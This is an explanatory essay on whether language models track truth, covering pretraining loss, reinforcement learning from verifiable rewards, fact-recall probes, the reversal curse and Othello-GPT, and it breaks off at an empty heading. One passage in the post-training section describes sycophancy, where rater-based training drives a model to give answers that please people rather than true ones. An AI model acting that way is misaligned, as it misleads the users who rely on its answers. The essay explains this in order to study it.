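# Do language models track truth and exercise judgement, or only reproduce patterns and relations?

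## What do pattern, relation, truth-tracking, judgement and wisdom mean when said of a language model?

A language model is an artificial neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and generates text by sampling from them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Developers first train a model to predict text, which does not reward truth as such. Yet the resulting chatbots answer many questions correctly, and some of their replies read like the advice of an experienced person. Sceptics say the models copy patterns from text. Others credit them with knowledge of how things are related, truth-tracking, judgement and, occasionally, wisdom. These are different claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

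### How a model is made and how it answers

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The network converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of simple calculating units. At every layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from the other tokens to each token's list, giving more weight to the more relevant tokens. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the network connect "it" with "class". The last layer gives the probability that each token in the vocabulary will come next.

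In pretraining, developers run the network over a large collection of web pages, books, articles and computer code, and adjust its weights (the strengths of the connections between units) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity to be maximised as the sum, over all tokens in a text, of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), averaged over the collection. A token contributes about −0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about −4.6 if the model gave it one hundredth. True and false sentences count in the same way. This training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a driver's question about a road, it might continue with an answer, or with another question like those that follow on a local forum.

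Post-training then rewards some outputs over others. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict good answers to prompts from a curated dataset. In training on human feedback, people compare responses, a second network typically learns to predict their preferences, and the model shifts towards responses that network scores highly. A verifiable reward replaces the raters with an automatic check, such as a unit test for a program or a proof checker. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the check as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and added the method as a final training stage.

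Reynolds (2026) points out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that the label "post-training" covers rewards for two different targets, a rater's approval and a passed test. The difference matters because a model can learn precisely what raters like while its statements become less accurate.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, shows the stages of training in unusual detail because its makers published the data, the code and the intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the version with 32 billion weights was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then on a smaller selection meant to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. The smaller selection already contained instructions and worked reasoning, so the line between pretraining and post-training is blurred.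 Post-training included fine-tuning on examples with long written-out reasoning, tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The run took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, with 47 of those days spent on the text-prediction stages, and cost an estimated $2.75 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading commercial model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders know much less about how developers train those models.

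To answer a question, the software samples one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until the response ends. Suppose a model gives "open" a probability of 0.6 and "closed" 0.3 after the words "The Mill Road bridge is". Repeated runs will then produce both answers, even though the bridge has not changed.

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle about something that is dark in the morning and lives up high until it is ground. A response without these steps gave "sugar cube", and one with them gave "coffee bean". Extra steps help when the model can work out the solution from the question and what it learned in training. They don't supply information missing from both. To provide that, developers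 add web search, databases, memory of earlier conversations and other tools, along with the code that connects them to the model.

### One question, five descriptions

Suppose a driver asks a chatbot, "Is the Mill Road bridge open tonight, and should I take it?"

A pattern is a statistical regularity in text, whether or not it corresponds to anything outside text. For example, questions about whether a road is open tend to be followed by answers of a similar form. A model relying only on that regularity might reply, "Yes, the Mill Road bridge is open tonight, and it's usually the quickest way across." That is a likely continuation, but it would be about as likely if the question named a different bridge, even one that never existed.

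Relational knowledge is information about how things or concepts relate to one another, such as that Paris is the capital of France. It adds content that stays the same across different wordings and supports inferences. In the driver's case, it includes the facts that a bridge carries a road over something, that a closure cuts the road there, and that traffic then needs another crossing. A reply that drew on it might be: "If the bridge is shut, you'll have to cross at Station Road, which adds about two miles." All of that can be correct without answering the driver's first question, because the Station Road route is about two miles longer whether or not the bridge is open.

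Truth-tracking means giving an answer because it is true, so that the answer would have been different had the facts been different. If the council closes the bridge at nine o'clock, a reply that tracks the truth changes from "open" to "closed" shortly afterwards. This can happen only if the model receives news of the closure, for example from a feed of current closures. The philosopher Robert Nozick built a theory of knowledge on conditions of this kind. Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" in a weaker sense, for a pattern of support that makes it reasonable to expect right answers to hold up under checks and in changed circumstances.

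The wording of an answer does not show whether it has such support. Reynolds gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". The sentence may come from a calibrated laboratory test, with logs and standards that would expose a mistake, or from a model working from text alone that produced it because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. It means the same in both cases and may be true in both. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the everyday example of a model that tells a customer which day a parcel will arrive without access to tracking data. Similarly, a chatbot without a closures feed may say "The bridge is open" and be right on most nights.

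The driver's second question, "should I take it?", calls for judgement, which means deciding a particular case by weighing the reasons that bear on it, where no rule settles the answer. Suppose the bridge is open but down to one lane, with a twenty-minute queue, while the way round is longer but clear. The driver is short of fuel and has a passenger due at the hospital. Answering with judgement means weighing the fuel against the delay and choosing a route, as in "Go round by Station Road; you have enough fuel for two extra miles, and the queue could make you late." If the driver had been in a lorry above the bridge's weight limit, the limit would have settled the question and no judgement would have been needed. The word "should" also makes this a normative judgement, which is about what ought to be done rather than what is the case or what drivers on a forum usually advise.

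Wisdom is good judgement about what matters in practice, including knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. A reply can compare the minutes and miles competently but overlook that the passenger's appointment makes a late arrival far worse than a wasted detour. A wise reply might be, "The last closure notice I can see is from six o'clock, and work was due to start at nine. With a hospital appointment, I wouldn't risk it. I'd go by Station Road, and if your passenger is in pain, you could ring the ward to say you're on your way." If the driver only wanted a pint of milk, "It's probably open, but it's worth checking the sign" could be the wiser answer.

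Each of these descriptions generally needs its own evidence, because something can fit one without fitting another. A working thermometer tracks the temperature without exercising judgement. A warning lamp wired to the barrier on the bridge tracks the closure better than most people in the town, though it has no information about how roads connect. A traffic officer relying on a bulletin that went out of date an hour ago may weigh a driver's reasons carefully and judge soundly, even though the officer's belief about the bridge does not track the truth. The exception is wisdom, which, as defined here, includes judgement.

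### Output, model and arrangement

The question "does it track the truth?" is incomplete until one says what "it" is. An output is a single piece of generated text. The model is the network with its weights, which don't change in ordinary use. Reynolds introduces the term *arrangement* for a language model together with the prompts, records, tools, sensors, checkers and human reviewers used for a given task. An arrangement includes only things that play a causal role in the task. A closures database that the software never consults is outside it, however good the database is, and so is the rest of human science.

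A model's output can be true even when the model does not track the truth. For example, a bridge is open at eight o'clock and closed by half past nine. At both times, a model without tools writes that the bridge is open, so its output is true at eight and false at half past nine. It did not track the state of the bridge at either time, because nothing that happened that evening could have reached its weights. If the same model is connected to a current feed, it writes "open" at eight and "closed" at half past nine. The model and feed together now track the truth, though the weights are the same. If the feed instead returns a copy saved yesterday, the reply may cite a source and look better supported than it did without the feed, but the model and feed no longer track the truth. Reynolds calls a source decorative when it does not constrain the output as the current feed does.

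The same distinction applies to training with verifiable rewards. During training, an automatic checker tests the model's answers for errors, and the results change the model's weights. The released model keeps the effects of this training but usually no longer has the checker. Reynolds remarks that a model that learned arithmetic with a checker still cannot tell anyone whether today's figure is right.

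Corrections from users raise the question of how long an arrangement lasts. If the driver writes back, "I'm at the bridge and there's a barrier across it", the arrangement may correct its answer at once for that conversation, but the next driver gets the old answer unless some memory carries the correction forward. There may even be something else that words like "judgement" could apply to. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the user's partner is best understood as a virtual entity bound to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware.

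Judgement and wisdom can also belong to different bearers. If an operator instructs a model to recommend the signed diversion in every case, the replies follow a rule, even if the model could have weighed the options without that instruction. If a duty officer reads each draft and corrects the poor ones, some of the judgement is the officer's. A single output is the weakest evidence, since one sentence of excellent advice might come from a wise person, a phrase book or chance. Drawing on cognitive science, Millière and Buckner distinguish performance, which is success on a task, from competence, the underlying ability, and treat performance as evidence of competence that further tests can overturn.

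### Disputes about words and disputes about models

Two people may agree on everything that happened between the driver and the chatbot but disagree over whether the chatbot judged, because one of them holds that only a conscious being can judge, or only someone who can be held accountable for the verdict. This is partly a disagreement about what "judge" means. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of a word. In his main example, taken from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and bystanders argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. They have nothing left to argue about once they distinguish two meanings of "going round". The man goes round the squirrel in the sense of passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not in the sense of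 being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

Chalmers's method of elimination is to bar the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. Without using "judge", we can ask the two people whether the reply about the bridge would have changed if the queue had been two minutes long, or if the driver had merely sounded more impatient. If their answers differ, they disagree about what the model does, and an experiment can help to decide between them. If they agree on all such questions, they may still disagree about whether the model is conscious. That is a genuine disagreement too, but settling it would not tell the driver whether the queue affected the advice. If they also agree about consciousness and accountability, they disagree only about the word. Chalmers also suggests splitting a contested word with subscripts. "Judgement₁" could mean deciding a case by weighing reasons,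 and "judgement₂" the same thing done by a conscious and accountable person, so a model might have judgement₁ without judgement₂.

Much writing on language models concerns what a system needs for words such as "say" and "believe" to apply to it. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, asks whether a system without a mind, intentions or conscious experience has said anything when it generates "The capital of France is Paris". *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) stresses that people, unlike models, learn language in a community with whom they share a world. A reader could accept this difference and still call a model's reply an answer. *The Polite Liar* denies that models have beliefs but still assesses their outputs as claims to knowledge, by asking whether the evidence available to the system supports them. Chalmers, in his work on conversations with models, speaks of "quasi-beliefs".

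Chalmers acknowledges that the test has limits. If a language has very few words for a subject, forbidding one of them may leave people unable to express a real disagreement. His example is a language whose only moral word is "good". "Ought" may be a similar word. If so, a dispute over whether a model can judge what ought to be done could be real even if no one can rephrase it without "ought". Quick experiments don't always settle factual disputes either. Millière and Buckner observe that researchers' assumptions about meaning and representation, often unstated, determine which findings they count as evidence.

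Some verbal questions also have practical consequences. Chalmers mentions "murder" and "torture", where what the word covers affects how people are treated. The same is true to some extent of "judgement". Suppose a highways department replaces its night duty officer with a chatbot, arguing that the chatbot exercises judgement. The department may be right that the chatbot's replies weigh drivers' reasons well. But if residents took "judgement" to mean that somebody would answer for a bad decision, they have lost that accountability, and measuring the replies would not reveal the loss.

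## Does training to predict text leave a model with nothing but patterns of text?

Many sceptics start from a model's training rather than its mistakes. They argue that if training only adjusted the weights to predict text, then predicting text is all the network does, however knowledgeable its answers sound.

### The argument from the training objective

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this argument its best-known phrase. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and the training data contain only the forms. Bender and Alexander Koller had made this point earlier, in a paper known for its thought experiment about an octopus. The 2021 paper argues that a model strings forms together according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). It says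 the text seems coherent because readers habitually work out what an author knows and intends, even when there is no author. The paper discussed BERT and GPT-3, which came before ChatGPT and before developers used verifiable rewards.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, put the argument in mathematical form. They treat each token in the vocabulary V as a point on a graph, with weighted arrows to the tokens that could follow it. After a context cₜ = (w₁, …, wₜ), the weights are the model's probabilities P(w | cₜ), so sampling a response is a random walk on the graph. Settings such as temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be chosen, change how widely the walk ranges but don't make truth a goal. The walk tends to stay among common phrases and familiar framings, which a reader may mistake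 for a settled belief. Quattrociocchi and colleagues find "no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations", because both come from the same distribution. They conclude that fluent falsehoods are a normal product of the process, and that a larger model only estimates the probabilities better.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, reach a related view from child psychology. They contrast transmission, which passes on what other people say and do whether or not it is correct, with truth-seeking, which checks ideas against the world and revises them. Children do both. They sometimes copy every step of an adult's action, including useless ones, but they also revise what adults have told them when direct evidence contradicts it. Yiu and colleagues class language models with writing, print and libraries as technologies for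 transmission. This comparison is more favourable than the one with a parrot, since a library can contain many truths. But other people had to discover those truths, and nothing in the training objective involves discovering them.

### What the best predictor of a mixed collection looks like

Pretraining minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. This is the sum of log-probabilities described earlier, averaged over tokens and with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. For a single next word it is

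L = −Σ p(x) log q(x),

where p(x) is the share of texts that continue with the word x, and q(x) is the probability that the model gives to x.

Suppose 1,000 training texts contain "The capital of Australia is", followed by "Canberra" in 700 and "Sydney" in 300. If the model assigns probability q to "Canberra" and 1 − q to "Sydney", its average loss on the next word is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

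| Probability given to Canberra | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The slope of the loss is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.7, so the best predictor reproduces the 70/30 split, including the wrong answers. A model that was nearly certain of the right answer would have more than twice the loss. Making the network bigger does not change where this minimum is, so Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right about scale on this point.

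An operator can set the software to choose the most likely token every time. It will then always answer "Canberra", but only because most of the texts were right. If 700 texts had named Sydney, it would always answer "Sydney".

The best prediction also depends on context. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 texts are encyclopaedia articles, and 196 of those name Canberra, as do 504 of the other 800 texts. The best predictor now gives Canberra 98% after the words "from an encyclopaedia" and 63% elsewhere, and its average loss falls from 0.61 to about 0.55. A network therefore predicts better if it can tell one kind of source from another, and people can use this by asking for an answer in the style of a careful source. The gain in accuracy depends on the encyclopaedia's editors having checked their facts, because the best predictor would also reproduce any old mistake they had copied.

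### From "trained to predict" to "only predicts"

The Canberra example supports the sceptics on what a base model will output. It is much weaker evidence about what happens inside the network, because the loss depends only on the output probabilities. A network that somehow stored Canberra as the real capital and Sydney as a common error would still minimise its loss by answering 70/30, just as a quiz-setter who knew the capital would answer 70/30 when asked to predict what a crowd would write.

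Networks trained on the same text-prediction objective can learn different ways of meeting it. For example, a collection of web pages will include sums such as 4,718 + 2,395 = 7,113, but most of the 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers never appear in it. A network that stored the sums it had seen would fail on the rest, while one that carried out addition would predict both. A network might also learn a set of shortcuts that works for most sums. To find out which of these a given network does, researchers have to test it on new cases or examine its internal workings, as they did with Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in a board game.

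The random-walk description also leaves out how the model computes the probability of each step. If the arrows between tokens had fixed weights, each token would depend only on the one before it, and the output would soon turn to nonsense. Quattrociocchi and colleagues avoid this by letting the weights depend on the whole context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible contexts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to store in a table, so the network has to compute the weights for almost every context it receives. The graph doesn't show whether that computation is crude or sophisticated.

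The description also fits systems that nobody would call indifferent to truth. Suppose a printer wired to an outdoor thermometer prints the correct temperature 99 times in 100 and a random number otherwise. Its output is a random walk over tokens, and its true and false reports come from the same distribution. It still tracks the temperature, because the thermometer reading determines the probability of each output. Anyone who assigned probabilities to a person's next word could describe the person's speech the same way.

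A sceptic can fairly reply that the printer has a thermometer, while a model working from its weights alone has only what it retained from old text. The training objective also doesn't guarantee that a model learns anything more than patterns, since a network may reach a low loss by whatever shortcuts the text allows. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, remark that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. That model would have the same objective and the same kind of network, and its loss could be just as low.

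Floridi and colleagues make the same point about explanations. A model asked why a car won't start on a cold morning may list a weak battery and thickened oil, then pick the battery as the most likely cause. Mechanics reason this way, but thousands of web pages about cars also follow this pattern. Floridi and colleagues accept that models recombine known pieces in new ways and are more than "dumb" parrots. But when a model outscores people on a reasoning test, they suspect that it was trained on many similar problems. They expect it to do worse when the format changes, so experiments can address the dispute.

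Yiu and colleagues ran such an experiment on the models of 2023. In one problem, they asked how to draw a circle without a compass, and offered a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. People usually mention rulers with compasses, but the teapot is the useful one here. Across a series of such problems, 42 children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time, and 30 adults did so 96% of the time. GPT-4 scored 76%, gpt-3.5-turbo 59%, Anthropic's Claude 58%, Google's FLAN-T5 46% and text-davinci-003 9%. When asked which objects go together, GPT-4 scored 83%, close to the adults' 85%.

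These results fit the hypothesis that models handle associations more easily than they find new uses for familiar objects. The best model scored nine points below the children. But all five models were trained mainly to predict text, and their scores ranged from 9% to 76%, so that training explains rather little about how well a model will do on the test.

### What rewards change

Post-training changes what counts as a good output, so neither the parrot argument nor the Canberra loss describes a finished chatbot. Suppose a checker returns 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney". The average reward is then q, the probability of answering "Canberra", so the optimal q is 100%, up from 70% under the Canberra loss. Developers may add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, which can leave some probability on "Sydney".

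If the checker is replaced with human raters who approve only answers they agree with, and 60% of them believe that Sydney is the capital, the average approval is 0.4q + 0.6(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0. Training on those ratings would drive the model to answer "Sydney" every time, making it less accurate than the base model. Real raters often know the answer or look it up, and then they reward the true answer. When they don't, the model learns to give answers that please them, a familiar problem called sycophancy.

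Some training can therefore favour true continuations over false ones. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that training on human feedback only adjusts statistical tendencies. That is accurate, but a tendency to give the right answer is also statistical, and it matters what produced it. Yiu and colleagues count some reinforcement learning as truth-seeking, especially in systems that act on the world and build models of it. Training a model to write programs that pass unit tests meets a narrow version of this condition, because whether a program runs correctly doesn't depend on what anybody wrote about it.

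The reward depends only on what the checker checks. In mathematics this is usually the final answer, so a solution with a wrong step that still happens to reach the right answer gets full reward. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding correct answers does not ensure either of two things people tend to assume about a model's written reasoning: that the reasoning causes the answer, and that a second model, given only the reasoning, could tell which answer it leads to.

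### Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw it out?

A model that scores better after this training may have learned something new, or it may have become more reliable at producing answers it could already produce occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish the two using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers passes the check.

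Suppose, again with invented figures, that a base model solves one problem in 20% of its attempts and a second in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

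Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt but worse with many, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, success at one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success at 256 attempts fell. Six training algorithms gave similar results. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though that check used only two competition problems. A model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model (distillation) did better than the base model at every number of attempts.

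Many attempts also give a model many chances to guess. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest that Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would hit any given answer about 63% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that measure, the trained models did better than the base models at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had foreseen the problem and checked some of the solutions by hand. Among the very hard AIME questions each model got right, the base model had at least one sound solution for five out of six, and the trained model for four out of six. Those samples are tiny, and their programming results are stronger evidence because a program hardly ever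 passes a full set of tests by luck.

Later work has found the same narrowing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) tested a model with 14 billion weights. Training raised its score by 2.1 points with one attempt per problem and by about 4.8 points with four to sixteen, but the base model solved more problems with 64. The paper calls the answer "decisive", which seems too strong for a test of one model on one task with 200 training steps. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also supports this view, finding that the method mostly amplifies lines of reasoning that dominate from the earliest stages of training.

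If these papers are right, a model that has learned only to predict text can already produce valid solutions to hard competition problems, which somewhat weakens the parrot argument. But that text may include worked solutions, as some of Olmo 3's did, and a sceptic can say that recombining familiar steps hundreds of times will occasionally produce a valid proof. Finding the one good attempt among 256 also takes an outside checker. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets one attempt and no checker, so greater reliability is a real gain for them, whatever its source.

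The opposing camp holds that new abilities can come from combining old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves single steps until long chains of them become possible. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time will complete a ten-step problem about six times in a million. At 90% per step, it will succeed about 35% of the time. Much of the disagreement is about whether to call this a new ability, because the model practically never produced the whole solution before, or a sharpening of old ones, because it could already do each step some of the time.

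Reinforcement learning can help models solve longer problems than those they trained on. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7. After training, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and with new arrangements of operations, although some lopsided arrangements stayed difficult. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after training on single problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, accuracy was 78%, compared with 58%. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they show that models did better on longer chains, but not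 that the base model could never have solved them.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit on how models learn to combine skills by reinforcement learning. Its models first learned separate algebra problems by supervised fine-tuning and then practised chains of three to five problems by reinforcement learning. They improved only if the fine-tuning had also included some chains of two, even though the separate problems had taught them every skill the chains required. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work in which models learned to combine skills by reinforcement learning alone.

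Such failures happen partly because a model can't learn from a success it never has. Every token has a probability above zero, so a model could in principle produce any solution. But if it solves a problem once in a million attempts, and training samples eight attempts each time the problem comes up, its first success will take about 125,000 rounds. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the debate unresolved and suggests that training sharpens what a model already does well but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise attributes many of the conflicting findings to how well the base model already suited the task. In ProRL, a long training effort it cites, models kept solving new kinds of problem on some difficult programming tasks but stopped improving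 on others.

Yue and colleagues, *Composition-RL* and *What Broke & Why* all used open models with 4 to 32 billion weights, whose base versions anyone can sample. Outsiders generally can't run the same comparison on the leading commercial models. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond what its base version can do.

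## What do models know about how things are related, and is that knowledge about the world?

A network with a low prediction error may have learned shortcuts or something more organised, so researchers have looked for the organisation directly. Many started with relational knowledge, because facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" are plentiful and a computer can mark the answers.

### Facts with a gap in them

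Researchers usually write a relational fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested models by turning each triple into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and having them rank about 21,000 words to fill it. The best model, Google's BERT-large, ranked the right word first for 32% of about 34,000 facts from the database Wikidata. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22%. BERT-large scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", but only 24% on many-to-many relations such as diplomatic relations between countries. Its wrong answers were generally of the right type. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, which was Florence, it gave Rome and Florence almost equal probability.

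Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might simply have learned which names appear near each other. "Dante" and "Florence" often appear together, but a model relying only on that association would complete "Dante died in ___" with "Florence", although he died in Ravenna. Asking about the same fact in several ways makes this shortcut less useful.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models had encoded 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. A fact counts as encoded if a model can usually supply it when given the original passage, cut off just before the answer. It counts as known only if the model usually answers four differently worded questions about it, two asking for the object and two for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them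 without written-out reasoning, and 11–12% with it. Rarity reduced recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth, but it could recall only 63% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 85% of the popular ones.

So the models of 2025 had far more relational knowledge than BERT, and Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing. But whether a model could use a fact still depended on how closely the question resembled the text it had learned the fact from.

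### Relations as maps inside the network

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked at how a network gets from a subject to an object. When a model reads "Miles Davis", its early and middle layers add information about him to the list of numbers for the last token of his name. Call that list s. Later layers turn s into another list, o, from which the network predicts "trumpet". The computation in between is complicated, but Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a simple formula could stand in for it:

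o ≈ βWs + b

The matrix W and the list b are specific to the relation "plays the instrument" and are the same for every musician, while β is a constant that corrects the scale. To find W and b, the researchers measured how small changes in s altered o for eight musicians and averaged the results. They then applied the formula to other musicians and counted how often it predicted the same first token as the full network.

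The formula matched GPT-J, a 2021 network, on most subjects for 48% of the 47 relations. It did badly on others, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive, even though the tests included only facts that GPT-J got right. Running the formula backwards gives a change to the numbers for Miles Davis that should make GPT-J predict "guitar". Such edits did steer GPT-J's predictions, so the formula describes something the network uses.

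Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same unevenness in a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights. The formula gave the same answer as the network 87.5% of the time for countries and their capitals, but only 7.5% of the time for people and their fathers. To explain the difference, they put each name into the neutral phrase "… is known for", which doesn't mention the relation, and measured how strongly the network's numbers already pointed to the answer. Across 28 relations, this measure predicted fairly well where the formula would work (a rank correlation of 0.74). A country's name already points the network to its capital, but a person's name rarely points it to their father. The formula therefore seems to recover mainly what the network already associates with a name.

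These scores measure agreement with the model's own answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. They also count only the first token, which inflates the scores for some relations. When asked where people studied, the model gave "University" as its first token for 54 of 91 people.

### The reversal curse

If a database lists Oasis as the band that played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, a user can find the band from the club or the club from the band. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, showed that a language model may be able to do only one of these. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. When a fact put the description before the name, the model later produced the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only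 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, the model produced the description from the name 50% of the time but never the name from the description, and it gave the right name no more probability than a random one.

GPT-4 showed a similar gap for real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given those same parents, named the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son. Models could reverse the relation when the fact was in the prompt, so the failure lay in what training had stored rather than in the logic.

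The name "reversal curse" is slightly misleading because, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes, swapping the two names in a statement is not always valid. "Anna is Ben's mother" implies that Ben is Anna's child, not that Ben is Anna's mother, so a proper test checks whether a model can infer the inverse relation.

The training objective explains much of the effect. Learning to predict the next token of "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" teaches a model to get from the name to the film, but doesn't require it to predict the name from the film. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, still found accuracy near zero on reversed facts after ordinary next-token training of Gemma 3, a 2025 model. When they hid words at random and trained BERT-large to restore them, it reversed 86% of the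 facts about fictional celebrities. If they never hid the name, the score fell to zero. Even the successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately. The models' internal activity for the two was far apart, and the researchers found no consistent linear step from one to the other, though a more complicated link may exist.

Leading models are now only modestly worse at recalling facts in reverse than in the original direction. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and the gap fell from nine points to two when the model wrote out its reasoning. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise answers that they failed to produce. A relation in a model's weights is therefore easier to retrieve in one direction than the other, unlike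 a database entry, which can be searched from either end.

### A network that kept track of a board

It is easier to tell what a model copied from text with board games than with facts about capitals, because researchers know every rule and every position. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours on the board, which a list of moves does not include.

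Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token stood for a square, and the network received no rules and no picture of a board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained the network again. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

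They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activity, to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, it misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when applied to an untrained network, so the probe was not simply computing the board from traces of the moves. A linear probe, which can compute less, misclassified more than 20% even on the trained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found a linear code in the same network by classifying discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

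A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network used this internal board, Li and colleagues altered its activity partway through a calculation until the probe read one disc as the other colour, then let the calculation continue. If the network used the board, it should now predict the legal moves for the altered position. Over 1,000 positions, it made an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed. Its original predictions, scored against the altered positions, would have averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, the altered position could never occur in a legal game, so memorised games cannot explain the network's success there. It averaged 0.06 errors, against 2.59 for its original predictions.

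The result also held for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. The training data mattered, however. A version of Othello-GPT trained on a much smaller set of championship games predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, and its internal representation of the board was harder to read.

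### Accurate orbits without gravity

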